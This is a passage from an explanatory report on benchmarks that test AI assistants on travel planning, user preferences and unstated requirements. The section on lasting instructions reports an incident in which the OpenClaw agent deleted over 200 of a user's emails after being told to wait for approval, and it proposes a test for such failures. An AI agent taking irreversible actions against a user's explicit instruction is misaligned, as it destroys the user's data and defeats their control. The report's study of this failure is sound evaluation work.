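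Partial marks are also useful in training. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, on TravelPlanner by rewarding good plans. The smaller model passed no tasks before training. When only a fully correct plan earned a reward, all five of its training runs collapsed, presumably because it had almost no successes to learn from. With partial marks for individual criteria, it fully passed 39.9% of tasks.

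### Later scores and what they depend on

Other developers have raised the score by building more elaborate systems around the language model. *ATLAS* (2025) and *TriFlow* (2025) divide the planning among several agents. *AutoRefine* (2026) turns past attempts into reusable skills and rules. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) presents a method called Mind Evolution, which generates many candidate plans and has a language model refine them. A stronger model then attempts any tasks that remain unsolved.

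| Source | Date | System | Tasks | Full task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | February 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo with search tools | 1,000 (test set) | 0.6% |
| *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* | January 2025 | Mind Evolution, with Gemini 1.5 Pro for unsolved tasks | Test set | 99.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | September 2025 | GPT-5 with search tools | 1,000 (test set) | 21.2% |
| *ATLAS* | September 2025 | Several cooperating agents | Test set | 35.0% |
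| Zhu and colleagues | September 2025 | Larger Qwen3 model after training | 1,000 (test set) | 56.9% |
| *TriFlow* | December 2025 | Several agents using GPT-4o | 180 (validation set) | 91.1% |
| *AutoRefine* | January 2026 | Agent with reusable skills and rules | 180 | 80.6% |

These scores do not show models steadily improving, since Mind Evolution reached 99.9% with an older model months before GPT-5 scored 21.2%. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* also reports that an earlier system scored 97.0% on the test set. In that system, GPT-4 translated the constraints into formal statements, and a solver (a program that searches for a result satisfying all of them) found the plan. Once someone has written the constraints in a form a program can check, meeting them all is largely a matter of searching hard enough.

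The developers in the table could study TravelPlanner's published rules before they began, and Zhu and colleagues rewarded their models for meeting those rules. An everyday assistant does not have that advantage, because each user brings new conditions. GPT-5, which was not trained to meet TravelPlanner's rules, met every stated constraint in 71.1% of its plans but every commonsense rule in only 23.4%, so most of its failures involved rules outside the request. Its average on the eight commonsense rules was 81.0%. If it met each rule independently at that rate, it would meet all eight in about 19% of plans (0.81^8), which is fairly close to the actual 23.4%.

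Requests from real people can be harder. *ChinaTravel* (Shao et al., 2026) collected travel requirements from 1,154 participants and used a program to check the plans. Systems that combine a language model with formal reasoning satisfied the constraints on 37.0% of the human requests, about ten times the rate for language models alone.

In July 2026 Qi and colleagues reported TREK results for 15 systems. GPT-5.6 did best, producing a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks, while the median system managed 6.6%. The program checks nine things, such as whether the traveller can get from one place to the next in time. GPT-5.6 passed at least 86.7% of the applicable tasks on eight of them, but only 46.3% on the ninth, which is whether the plan meets needs the traveller had not stated. Its average across the nine is therefore at least 82%, and most of the gap between that and 46.2%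 comes from missing those unstated needs.

TREK also includes 267 requests that no plan can satisfy. An assistant passes one of these only if it declines and gives the right reason, such as a budget that is too low. If a test had only solvable requests, an assistant that always produces a plan could get full marks, even though a user with an impossible budget needs to know that before paying a deposit.

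### The best of the acceptable options

A plan can meet every stated constraint and still waste the user's money. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 281 trips to American national parks. A simulated user reveals the constraints gradually in conversation and asks for the best result by a stated measure, such as the lowest price. The researchers filled a database with hotel and flight offers from Booking.com. A program goes through every combination, discards those that break a constraint and ranks the rest. It can then check whether the assistant's choice is acceptable and whether it is among the best 5% or 10% of acceptable choices.

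In one task, a solo hiker wants the cheapest six nights near Death Valley in August 2025, for no more than $1,400. During the conversation, the hiker adds that the hotel must have air conditioning and be within 40 km of the park. The database has 51 offers that meet all these conditions, and the cheapest costs $1,062.60. An assistant could choose any of them without breaking a constraint, but the hiker might then pay up to $337 more than necessary.

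The commercial models that Qin and colleagues tested found an acceptable option in 70–90% of tasks but a near-best one in only 20–60%. The measurements were fairly stable, with Claude Sonnet 4 choosing an option among the best 10% in 39.4–41.6% of tasks across five runs. Picking at random from the acceptable options would do so in about 10% of tasks, so the models did optimise to some extent.

The models often stopped searching too soon. Qin and colleagues asked two models for the cheapest trip from New York to Yellowstone at any time in August. GPT-5 sampled dates throughout the month and focused on midweek departures, which are cheaper on average in the database. Claude Sonnet 4 tried two dates without explaining why, and chose hotel dates that did not match the flights. Newer models rarely failed because they misused the search tools. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made errors in 0.3% of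 its calls.

More searching helps only if the model can compare what it finds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made more than 30 different searches, and when it did, its success rate fell. Letting it write small programs to search the database raised the share of its choices that ranked in the best 10% from 57% to 66%. Asking a model to double-check its answer made no significant difference. GPT-5's choice was among the best 5% in 52.4% of tasks with suspicious users and 55.6% of tasks with trusting ones.

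Some COMPASS users give a wish list instead of a single measure. One wants a hotel near Grand Teton with eight features, including a gym, a spa, an airport shuttle and a fridge in the room. The best available hotel has six of them. Every answer would fail if all eight were required, so Qin and colleagues count how many the hotel has, which suits preferences better. But their count values the fridge as much as the spa, and a real guest might gladly give up the fridge and the shuttle for the spa. COMPASS defines the "best" option by a simple formula that the user has stated, which is easier to maximise than a real person's utility U.

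Ranking also doesn't show how much worse a choice is than the best option. The best 5% is two or three offers in the Death Valley task, but nearly 1,000 in another task with 19,589 acceptable packages. The difference from the best option, in dollars or wishes, would be easier to interpret.

### Applying preferences the assistant already has

Users often want more than the lowest price. In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 56 users with more than 2,000 preferences between them, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. Assistants use 66 tools to order deliveries, arrange local services and book travel for these users, and a model judge marks the results against a rubric. Normally the assistant has to work out the preferences from past conversations and behaviour, but in one experiment Chen and colleagues supplied the true preferences for each task.

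Scores improved only slightly. DeepSeek models reached 52.7% and Claude models 51.2%, while Kimi and MiniMax models stayed below 44%. Knowing what a user wants is therefore only part of the problem. When Chen and colleagues examined the failures of two DeepSeek models in the ordinary version of the test, they found that the assistants often chose popular or highly rated items over ones that fitted the user, like booking Harbour Kitchen for its 4.8 rating. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify the failures, so the breakdown depends on the accuracy of its classifications.

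Chen and colleagues also ran every task four times to measure consistency. In the ordinary version, where the assistant could read the user's full history, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average success rate, at 50.3% of runs. It succeeded in all four runs on 33.7% of tasks and in at least one run on 66.4%. If every run had an independent 50.3% chance of success, those figures would have been about 6% and 94%. Instead, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. For a constraint such as an allergy, the share of tasks with four successes matters most, because an assistant that avoids shellfish three times out of four is not safe to use.

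### Instructions that have to last

A user may state a constraint once and expect it to hold for the rest of the task. *Trip+* (2026) tests this with 153 travel-planning conversations containing 570 user messages, in which users change their minds or events disrupt the plan. After each message, the assistant can produce a plan, ask for clarification or report that no solution exists. A program then checks whether the result still meets the user's earlier requirements. *Trip+* reports that current agents often fail to retain these requirements, even when their plans are feasible.

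In COMPASS, Qin and colleagues found that the more messages a user took to reveal all the constraints, the less often models found one of the best options. Most models also met the constraints much less often when a task had more than seven, even after the user had pointed out violations. The drop was smaller for GPT-5 and Claude models.

The conversations in Trip+ average fewer than four user messages, while an agent that sorts a mailbox may take hundreds of actions. If the agent has a 99.9% chance of following an instruction at each of 200 steps, independently, it has an 82% chance of following it throughout. At 99% per step, the chance falls to 13%. Losing the instruction from the model's context is worse still, because every later step is then at risk.

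Something like this may have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who was using the AI agent OpenClaw to manage her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest emails to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. When she connected it to her larger main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails without her approval. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue describes failing to stop the agent from her phone and running to her Mac mini. Her screenshot shows the agent issuing a command to delete everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Fortune (2026) also reported the incident.

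Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to context compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software shortens the earlier part of a long session to make room. If the shortened version omits an instruction to wait, the model continues without it. That would explain why the agent behaved well on the test inbox, but confirming it would take the full record of the text the model received. The agent later wrote to Yue that it had violated her instruction, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, but this is weak evidence about the cause because a language model can write such a reply just from reading the complaint.

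One case shows that an agent can break a plainly stated constraint on a real person's data after weeks of good behaviour, but it can't establish how often OpenClaw or any other agent does so. To estimate that rate, researchers could give an agent the same instruction, fill copies of a mailbox with enough email to force compaction, and count the runs in which it deletes anything before the user agrees. They would need to check the action log as well as the final inbox, because the inbox would look correct if the agent had deleted exactly the right emails without permission. They could then repeat the test with a mail program that blocks every deletion until the user approves it, so that the constraint no longer depends on the model's memory.

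## Can the assistant learn preferences from past conversations and behaviour?

To respect an allergy that a user mentioned months ago, the assistant has to find the remark in the user's history, work out what it implies, and apply that to a request that may not mention the allergy.

Researchers usually test this by writing a conversation in which the user reveals a preference, placing that conversation among unrelated ones, and ending with a question that the preference affects. A grader checks whether the answer respects the preference. Because the researchers chose the preference, they know what a good answer looks like, which would be much harder to establish from a stranger's real chat history.

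### A seafood allergy and a trip to Japan

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind called PrefEval. In one item, the user says they dislike eating seafood because of an allergy. After some conversations about other things, the user asks which Japanese dishes to try on a visit, without mentioning the allergy. A typical answer would include sushi. A good answer might suggest grilled chicken skewers and warn that many Japanese broths contain fish.

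In another version of the item, the user never mentions an allergy. The assistant suggests four dinners, including a seafood platter, and the user replies that the platter is "too seafood-heavy for my liking" but the others will work. The user then asks the same question about Japan, and the assistant has to infer the preference from one rejected option.

The two versions give the assistant different information. An allergy is a constraint, while the remark about the platter suggests only a taste, and someone who finds a whole platter too much might still enjoy a little sushi. Zhao and colleagues judge answers to both versions against the same preference, so a reasonable answer to the second could fail.

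PrefEval has 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions on 20 topics, including restaurants, fitness and technology. Each pair comes in three versions, for 3,000 in total. In the third version, the user reveals the preference in one sentence of a longer conversation about something else. The unrelated conversations come from real exchanges between people and chatbots and can total up to 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

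The assistant either writes an answer or chooses one of four options, only one of which fits the preference. Claude 3 Sonnet marks the written answers. An answer passes if it respects the preference and helps with the question. The model also checks whether the answer acknowledges the preference or invents a different one, which helps explain failures. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of the model's decisions by hand and found errors in 5%. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, still includes the test among its benchmarks.

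### Knowing a preference and using it

As the conversation grew, Claude 3 Sonnet's written answers changed in how well they followed the user's earlier preferences, both with and without a sentence reminding the model to consider them.

| How the user reveals the preference | 200 tokens, no reminder | 3,000 tokens, no reminder | 3,000 tokens, reminder | 103,000 tokens, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
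| States it outright | 80% | 13% | 99% | 55% |
| Rejects or accepts options | 41% | 7% | 91% | 55% |
| Mentions it in a longer conversation | 19% | 7% | 93% | 56% |

At 3,000 tokens, the reminder raised adherence to stated preferences from 13% to 99%, and to implied preferences from 7% to more than 90%. The model could evidently find and apply a stated preference, but seldom did so without the reminder. At 103,000 tokens, the reminder helped much less, presumably because the model had more trouble finding the preference.

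Choosing an option was much easier than writing an answer. With a stated preference and no reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet chose correctly 74% of the time at 3,000 tokens and 49% at 103,000, compared with 13% and 8% for written answers. Guessing would score 25% on multiple choice. The multiple-choice instructions are to pick the option that fits the user's preference, which is itself a reminder. Across models, methods and lengths, the two scores correlated at 0.73. Multiple choice is therefore a reasonable way to rank systems, but it can greatly overstate how often they would respect a preference in conversation.

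Zhao and colleagues tested some newer models only on the restaurant questions. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, respected a stated preference in 71% of answers after 10 turns of conversation but in only 5% after 300 turns. A reminder raised the 300-turn figure to 43%. With the same reminder, the older o1-preview reached 98%, so the effect of length varies greatly between models.

### Less obvious hints

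Guo, Li and colleagues argue in *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) that PrefEval's implied preferences are hardly implicit. One user almost states a preference by rejecting an option and saying why, and another asks for a gluten-free snack because of a severe intolerance. Guo and colleagues also think that PersonaBench, a 2025 test that uses invented profiles and private documents, mainly measures whether a model can retrieve isolated preferences from unrelated text.

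The RealPref test has 100 invented users with 13 preferences each, each paired with a question, for 1,300 pairs in total. Ten of each user's preferences appear in the conversation history, each in one of four forms. The user may state the preference directly, mention it during a related conversation, or only hint at it, for instance by wondering how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day. In the fourth form, the evidence is spread over several conversations. For example, a user plans to try the gym, later admits they can't stick to it, and later still says a group dance class feels great.

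Guo and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A model judge scored each written answer from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, fit with it, and general quality. Scores fell as the hints became less explicit and as the history grew longer. The decline was clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, perhaps because the other models made little use of preferences in any form, so their scores had less room to fall. In a history of 142,000 tokens, scores were also lower when most of the unrelated conversations came after the user's own than when they were mixed in with them. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences are unreliable.

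The remaining three preferences per user never appear in the history, but follow from ones that do. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. Models did worse on these questions than on the others. However, the expected answer is a guess by GPT-4.1, which generated the data, and a real person who buys those beauty products might not care whether their cleaning products are eco-friendly. Guo and colleagues did try to exclude far-fetched inferences, such as concluding that someone who likes bullet points in work emails is impatient and wants blunt replies.

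### Recall and inference

*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on the observation that most people use chatbots as tools and rarely tell them about their tastes. For example, a user might ask for help with an email that mentions where they like to eat. The assistant has to polish the email and also learn the user's preference for when they later ask for a restaurant.

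The researchers used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 users with more than 20,000 preferences. They turned each preference into a conversation of two to six turns about an everyday task, such as translating a message or asking about a photograph. One user's combined conversations total up to 32,000 tokens. A longer version adds unrelated conversations about coding and mathematics, for a total of 128,000 tokens. The test has 5,000 questions, which assistants can answer in writing or by choosing one of four options. Only about 30% of the generated questions passed the filters, one of which removed any question that a model could answer without the conversation history.

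Jiang and colleagues tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5-Chat. GPT-5-Chat chose the right option 45.6% of the time and passed on 46.2% of written answers. Three copies of GPT-5-Chat marked the written answers, including its own. Averaged over all six models and both lengths, accuracy varied with the kind of preference:

| Preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of someone with the user's background | 48.9% ± 5.7 |
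| Neutral | 41.6% ± 3.3 |
| Runs against a stereotype | 33.0% ± 5.0 |
| Stays the same | 40.1% ± 2.7 |
| Changes during the history | 35.4% ± 10.5 |
| Belongs to the user | 42.1% ± 4.9 |
| Belongs to someone else, and the model must not attribute it to the user | 17.5% ± 11.7 |

A model that ignored a user's remarks and guessed from their age, job and nationality would do well on stereotypical preferences and badly on those that defy a stereotype. The gap of 16 percentage points in accuracy between the two suggests that the models rely partly on such guesses. Accuracy on preferences that defy a stereotype is therefore the better measure of what a model has learned about an individual.

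The 17.5% figure concerns cases such as a user who pastes in a friend's message for translation. If the friend loves sushi, the assistant should not conclude that the user does. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the models may be attributing other people's tastes to the user, although the results varied widely. The 4.7-point difference between stable and changing preferences is weaker evidence, because it is smaller than the 10.5-point spread in the results for changing preferences.

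Shortening the history in PersonaMem-v2 from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens did not significantly improve the results. If the models had failed mainly because they couldn't find the evidence, removing three quarters of the text should have helped. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is interpreting subtle evidence, and they note that models trained to reason at length, such as o4-mini, did best. PrefEval's scores fell sharply as the history grew longer, but its preferences were easy to understand once found. The conversations removed from PersonaMem-v2 were about code and mathematics, which are easy to tell apart from remarks about food or pets, so a model might still struggle to find one remark about food among many others.

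### Training a model to infer preferences

Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 18,000 similar questions about users who did not appear in the test. They first trained it on good answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fitted the user. The trained model scored 53.8% on multiple choice and 56.0% on written answers, about 8 and 10 points higher than GPT-5-Chat.

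Another version of the model kept a written memory instead of rereading the whole history. It read the history in up to eight chunks of at most 5,000 tokens. After each chunk Cᵢ, it rewrote its memory using only that chunk and the previous memory:

Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)

Here f is the language model, and the memory could hold at most 2,048 tokens. The model received the user's question only after the last chunk, so it had to select what to keep without the question. Training rewarded the model when its final memory led to a good answer. This version scored 55.2% on multiple choice and 60.7% on written answers, with a sixteenth of the input. One of its memories noted a mild pollen allergy and a habit of avoiding grassy places in spring. The user could read and correct such a note.

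The training and test questions came from the same process, so the model may partly have learned how that process hides preferences. GPT-5-Chat judged written answers in both training and testing, so the model may also have learned to write answers that GPT-5-Chat scores highly. Such learning can be narrow. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained the model on multiple-choice questions alone, and it scored 13.1 points lower on written answers than with mixed training.

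### Preferences that change over time

Old evidence can mislead an assistant when a user's life changes. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes philosophical discussion in the form of questions, then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but never says she wants a different style of answer. Later she asks whether being respected matters more than being liked. An assistant that replies with more questions gives her the wrong kind of answer, even though it has correctly remembered the preference she stated.

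HorizonBench contains 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 invented users, each with a six-month conversation history averaging about 163,000 tokens. If a preference has changed, one of the five options fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of questions correctly. When models answered wrongly about a changed preference, they chose the outdated option 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. Accuracy was also 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. These effects are consistent but small, and most wrong answers did not fit the old preference.

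A smaller experiment separates recall from inference more directly. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave the models only the conversations about the old preference, the life event and the new preference. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, GPT-6 Astra gained 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon gained 11. Both models already had all the relevant conversations, so much of the difficulty lay in inferring what the life event implied.

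That also limits how much searching the history can help. Zhao and colleagues found that giving a model the five past exchanges most similar to the question was usually the best method on PrefEval. On HorizonBench's changed preferences, similar methods lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 52.1% to 42.2% or less. A conversation about a promotion may not mention discussion styles, so a search for text similar to the question tends to miss it. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than a random selection of the same size.

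An assistant would also make mistakes if it revised its beliefs about a person's preferences after every life event. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate related preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of 470 events produced a large change, meaning that at least two of the six related ratings, but not all six, shifted by three points or more out of seven. Even when a preference does change, the event may not reveal the new one. Three people read about the life events in 60 HorizonBench questions, and a majority of them agreed with the expected answer on 86.7% of the questions, so the expected answer is doubtful for the other eight. In real use, the assistant could ask the person when the new preference is unclear.

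### Learning from corrections

Users also reveal preferences by reacting to what the assistant has just done. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) used such reactions to train reusable behaviours, such as giving concise answers or teaching through questions. Each behaviour has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a language model whose original weights stay fixed.

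During training, an adapter writes an answer and receives feedback on it. For single answers, another model explains what to change and what to keep. In tutoring conversations, the feedback is the next reply from a simulated student, who might complain that the tutor keeps reciting facts. The original model is then given the description of the behaviour and the feedback, and calculates the probability of each possible next token at every point in the answer. The researchers adjust the adapter to bring its probabilities closer to these, unless the answer needed no correction. Finally, they train a small program called a router to choose one or more adapters based on the user's current request or conversation.

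A model judge compared the trained adapters' results with those of other methods on 499 requests, counting a tie as half a win. The trained adapters won 61.7% of comparisons with a model that was given written descriptions of the same behaviours, but only 54.4% of comparisons with other adapters trained to imitate corrected answers.

Shen and colleagues also tested the router on simulated students whose preferred teaching style changed without warning. The router could react only after a student's reply gave some sign of the change. Even so, students raised no objection in 76.7% of their replies, compared with 79.2% for a system that knew about each change in advance. These changes were far easier to detect than those in HorizonBench, because a dissatisfied student soon complained.

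The router uses only the current request or conversation, so the method does not build up knowledge of one user over months. The router also chooses from a short list of behaviours that the researchers defined, so it could make an assistant's answers shorter but could not learn that a particular user is allergic to shellfish. Models supplied the feedback, played the students and judged the results, so the win rates do not show how much real users would notice the difference.

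### Learning by watching

The interface agents of 1993 learned by watching their users, and researchers now test whether language models can do something similar in a simulated home. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to prepare an apple, which leaves open whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it. In the test, the assistant sees three examples of the user's past behaviour, then has to carry out a new instruction in a different room.

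The benchmark covers 290 preferences. The main experiments focus on where things go and how to handle them, such as keeping eggs in the fridge, and on the order of tasks, such as cleaning a surface before putting anything on it. Some models received video, while others received an accurate written log of each action. GPT-5.5 identified 85.25% of the preferences from the logs. Without any examples, it identified 50.36%, because people often keep things where common sense suggests.

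That comparison shows how much the model learned from the user. The examples raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on storage and handling from 82.01% to 92.48%, a gain of about 10 points, and on the order of tasks from 18.71% to 78.01%, a gain of about 59 points. If a test reported only the scores with examples, GPT-5.5 would seem better at learning storage habits than task order, even though most of its storage score required no knowledge of the user.

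Xu, Yang and colleagues also measured how many steps of each plan were wrong, missing or unnecessary. For storage and handling, correct plans averaged about 16 steps. GPT-5.5 made 6.07 errors per plan when it planned directly from the examples, 2.41 when it first wrote down the preference it had inferred, and 0.14 when the researchers told it the preference. Nearly all the remaining error came from inferring the preference. In VitaBench 2.0, by contrast, supplying the true preferences improved scores only slightly. Even with the preferences, those assistants had to choose among many products and services, whereas a rule about where to put an apple determines most of the plan.

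Video was much harder to learn from. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 57.69% of preferences overall. Its accuracy on the order of tasks was 68.21% when the new task was in the same room as the examples and 52.10% when it was somewhere else, so it may have learned partly from the surroundings. The experiment gave every model the relevant examples, whereas an assistant in a real home would first have to find them among months of recordings.

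### The limits of planted preferences

Multiple-choice options can reveal a planted preference to a model that has never seen the history. If the question about Japanese food offers sushi, grilled eel, crab hotpot and chicken skewers, the chicken stands out, and a model could choose it without knowing about the allergy. Guo and colleagues point out that dislikes always carry this risk, because the wrong options share the feature the user dislikes. When they showed models one option at a time and asked whether it suited the user, scores were generally closer to chance.

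Filtering out questions that models can answer without the history helps, but it also lowers the scores. Li and colleagues kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without the history, which left 9.4% of their candidates. This removes questions where the obvious answer is right, so a model that ignores the user can do worse than guessing. Ten of the 25 models scored below 20%. When only three of the five models had to fail, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. A HorizonBench score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that an assistant would misjudge its user 70% of the time in everyday use.

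PrefEval's written questions are also unusually difficult, because Zhao and colleagues designed them so that an ordinary answer would probably break the preference. Suppose that only one in 20 everyday requests is like this, and that an assistant respects the preference in 13% of those cases. It would then break a preference in about 4% of all requests. If it also brought up irrelevant preferences in a tenth of the other requests, it would spoil another 9.5% of all requests, but a test in which the planted preference always matters would not detect this. RealPref even gives marks for mentioning the preference, which could favour an assistant that brings up a user's tastes at every opportunity.

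Language models invented nearly all of these users, whose preferences are tidier than those of real people. A real user might share an account with a partner, or claim to love running but never go. Real shopping records contain these complications, but they don't show why someone bought something. The study of 160 people offers a partial solution, because its participants rated their preferences before and after real events. Researchers could also collect the same people's conversations with an assistant, with their consent, and test whether a model can predict the later ratings.

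## Does the assistant respect requirements that nobody stated?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to mute their phone during a doctor's appointment this afternoon. The assistant finds the appointment in the calendar and schedules Do Not Disturb from 15:00 to 15:45. The phone's confirmation includes a note that alarms will still sound. At 15:30, a nap alarm the user had forgotten about goes off in front of the doctor. The user had never said anything about alarms, so neither a careful reading of the request nor a search of old conversations would have helped.

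*Implicit Intelligence and Agent‑as‑a-World* (Sirdeshmukh, 2025) gives this as an example of a requirement that an assistant should respect even though nobody states it. A test can fairly include such a requirement only if the assistant can discover it with the means it has, because otherwise the assistant can pass only by luck. Here it could have listed the alarms or taken the hint in the phone's reply. People must also agree that the requirement holds, and few would want a muted phone to ring in a doctor's office. If people don't agree, a failure may just mean that the assistant and the test's author have different ideas of good service.

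Another of Sirdeshmukh's examples meets the second condition less clearly. A user says they are going to bed and asks the assistant to turn the lights off. The calendar shows a film night with friends in the media room, so that light should stay on. One bedroom light is also on, and the expected answer leaves it on because somebody is using the room. But the bedroom might be the user's own, and someone going to bed probably wants that light off.

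The two conditions make it hard to write a difficult test. Strong models will usually satisfy a requirement that is easy to find and obvious to everyone. To make the test harder, the test writer has to hide the requirement better or choose one that fewer people would think of, and either change can make the test less fair.

### A simulated phone

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, present 205 scenarios in which an assistant operates a simulated iPhone. The scenarios fall into four categories.

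| Category | Scenarios | Example request | What the user expects but does not say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb, during a medical appointment | Emergency contacts can still get through |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Active projects and files with no backup stay |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward the project emails to a new supplier | Internal comments about pricing stay private |
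| Accessibility | 33 | Set up video calls with my grandmother, from a user with impaired vision | Larger text, high contrast and voice guidance |

Each scenario is a text file that gives the date and time, the phone model, and typically three to five apps or settings, each with its current values and a few actions the assistant can take. The file also contains a rubric and rules for what happens when the assistant acts. The assistant sees the request and the available actions, but not the values, the rules or the rubric. The assistant is told that it must use actions such as "list" or "get" to learn the state of the phone.

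A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulates the phone. When the assistant chooses an action, Claude checks that the action is possible, applies the hidden rules, updates the values and returns the response specified in the file. This continues until the assistant declares the task complete or reaches 50 steps. GPT-5.2 then uses the record of actions and the final state of the phone to judge whether each criterion was met. Researchers can add an app by describing it in the file, whereas a conventional simulator would need new code.

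The scenarios don't warn the assistant about mistakes. If it deletes the wrong file, the phone reports success, and the mistake affects only its score. A warning would reveal the answer, but a real phone often asks for confirmation before deleting something, which gives a careless assistant a second chance.

### One pair of AirPods for two people

In one accessibility scenario, the user asks the assistant to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can wear one and listen to a podcast. The podcast is playing through the user's own AirPods, and the colleague's pair is not yet paired with the phone. Mono audio is off, so each earbud plays only one side of a stereo recording. The balance, which runs from 0 (left) to 1 (right), is at 0.85, so the left earbud is much quieter. To pass, the assistant has to leave the phone in a state that meets four criteria:

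1. The colleague's AirPods are paired and connected.
2. Mono audio is on, so that each person hears the whole recording.
3. The balance is between 0.45 and 0.55, so that both people hear it at a similar volume.
4. The podcast is playing through the connected AirPods.

The user asked for the first and can reasonably expect the fourth. But under one of the hidden rules, changing the mono setting pauses the podcast, so the assistant has to start it again to satisfy the fourth.

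GPT-5 met all four criteria in eight steps. It listed the audio devices, paired the colleague's AirPods, checked which device was in use and connected the new pair. It then read the audio settings, turned on mono audio, centred the balance at 0.5 and resumed the podcast. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report that, across 11 models, 89% turned on mono audio but only 11% also centred the balance.

The second and third criteria are easy to discover, because one action shows both settings. Most people would agree that two people sharing a podcast should both be able to hear it. But balance is an accessibility setting, and a user with weaker hearing in one ear may have chosen 0.85 on purpose. GPT-5 left it at 0.5 with mono audio on, so the user would have to notice the change and undo it before listening alone. The rubric does not require the assistant to restore the settings or mention the change, so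 an assistant can get full marks and still neglect something the user would expect. In other scenarios, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter treat a failure to plan for undoing temporary changes as a fault.

### Scores and steps

The February 2026 paper covers 16 models. Labelbox, where its authors work, has since added others to its online leaderboard, *Implicit intelligence*, which also gives the average number of steps per scenario. The table shows a selection of models, run without the optional settings that make them reason for longer.

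| Model | Reported | Full task success | Average criteria met | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 52.7% | 74.8% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | February 2026 | 48.3% | 72.7% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | February 2026 | 44.9% | 71.4% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 43.9% | 69.4% | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | March 2026 | 42.4% | 68.7% | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 39.5% | 68.0% | 4.8 |
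| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 38.5% | 67.3% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 33.7% | 62.3% | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | February 2026 | 30.2% | 59.8% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 27.3% | 58.6% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | February 2026 | 20.5% | 53.2% | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | February 2026 | 4.9% | 37.8% | 5.1 |

Most of the full-success figures have a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. The drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is far too large for chance to explain. The drop of about 11 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 is less certain because the two ranges overlap slightly. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored about 10 points below Claude Opus 4.6. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter conclude that newer models do not automatically get better at respecting unstated requirements, and suggest that performance depends more on what developers emphasise in training than on general ability.

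A more specific explanation is that the later models may have done less checking before they finished, since GPT-5.1 averaged 3.6 steps and GPT-5.2 averaged 4.3, compared with 5.6 for GPT-5. More checking is not enough on its own, though. Gemini 3 Flash took more steps than any other model in the table but passed fewer than a third of the scenarios, and the small open model Gemma 3n E4B took 5.1 steps but passed almost none.

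Letting models reason for longer made little difference. GPT-5.2 gained 1.4 points and Claude Opus 4.5 1.5, while GPT-5 lost 3.4. According to the leaderboard's summary, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 18.2 points from extra reasoning, but the leaderboard's table shows a fall from 28.3% to 27.8%. The leaderboard also lists DeepSeek-R1 at 34.6%, while the paper lists it at 22.4%. The paper's other scores match the leaderboard's, but these errors are a reason not to rely on any single figure from the leaderboard. Labelbox says it last updated the page on 10 March 2026, and the page has no results for newer models such as GPT-5.5.

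### What the assistants overlooked

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which an assistant met some criteria but missed others that it could have discovered. Because they selected these runs, the percentages below indicate which mistakes are common, but not how often assistants make them in general.

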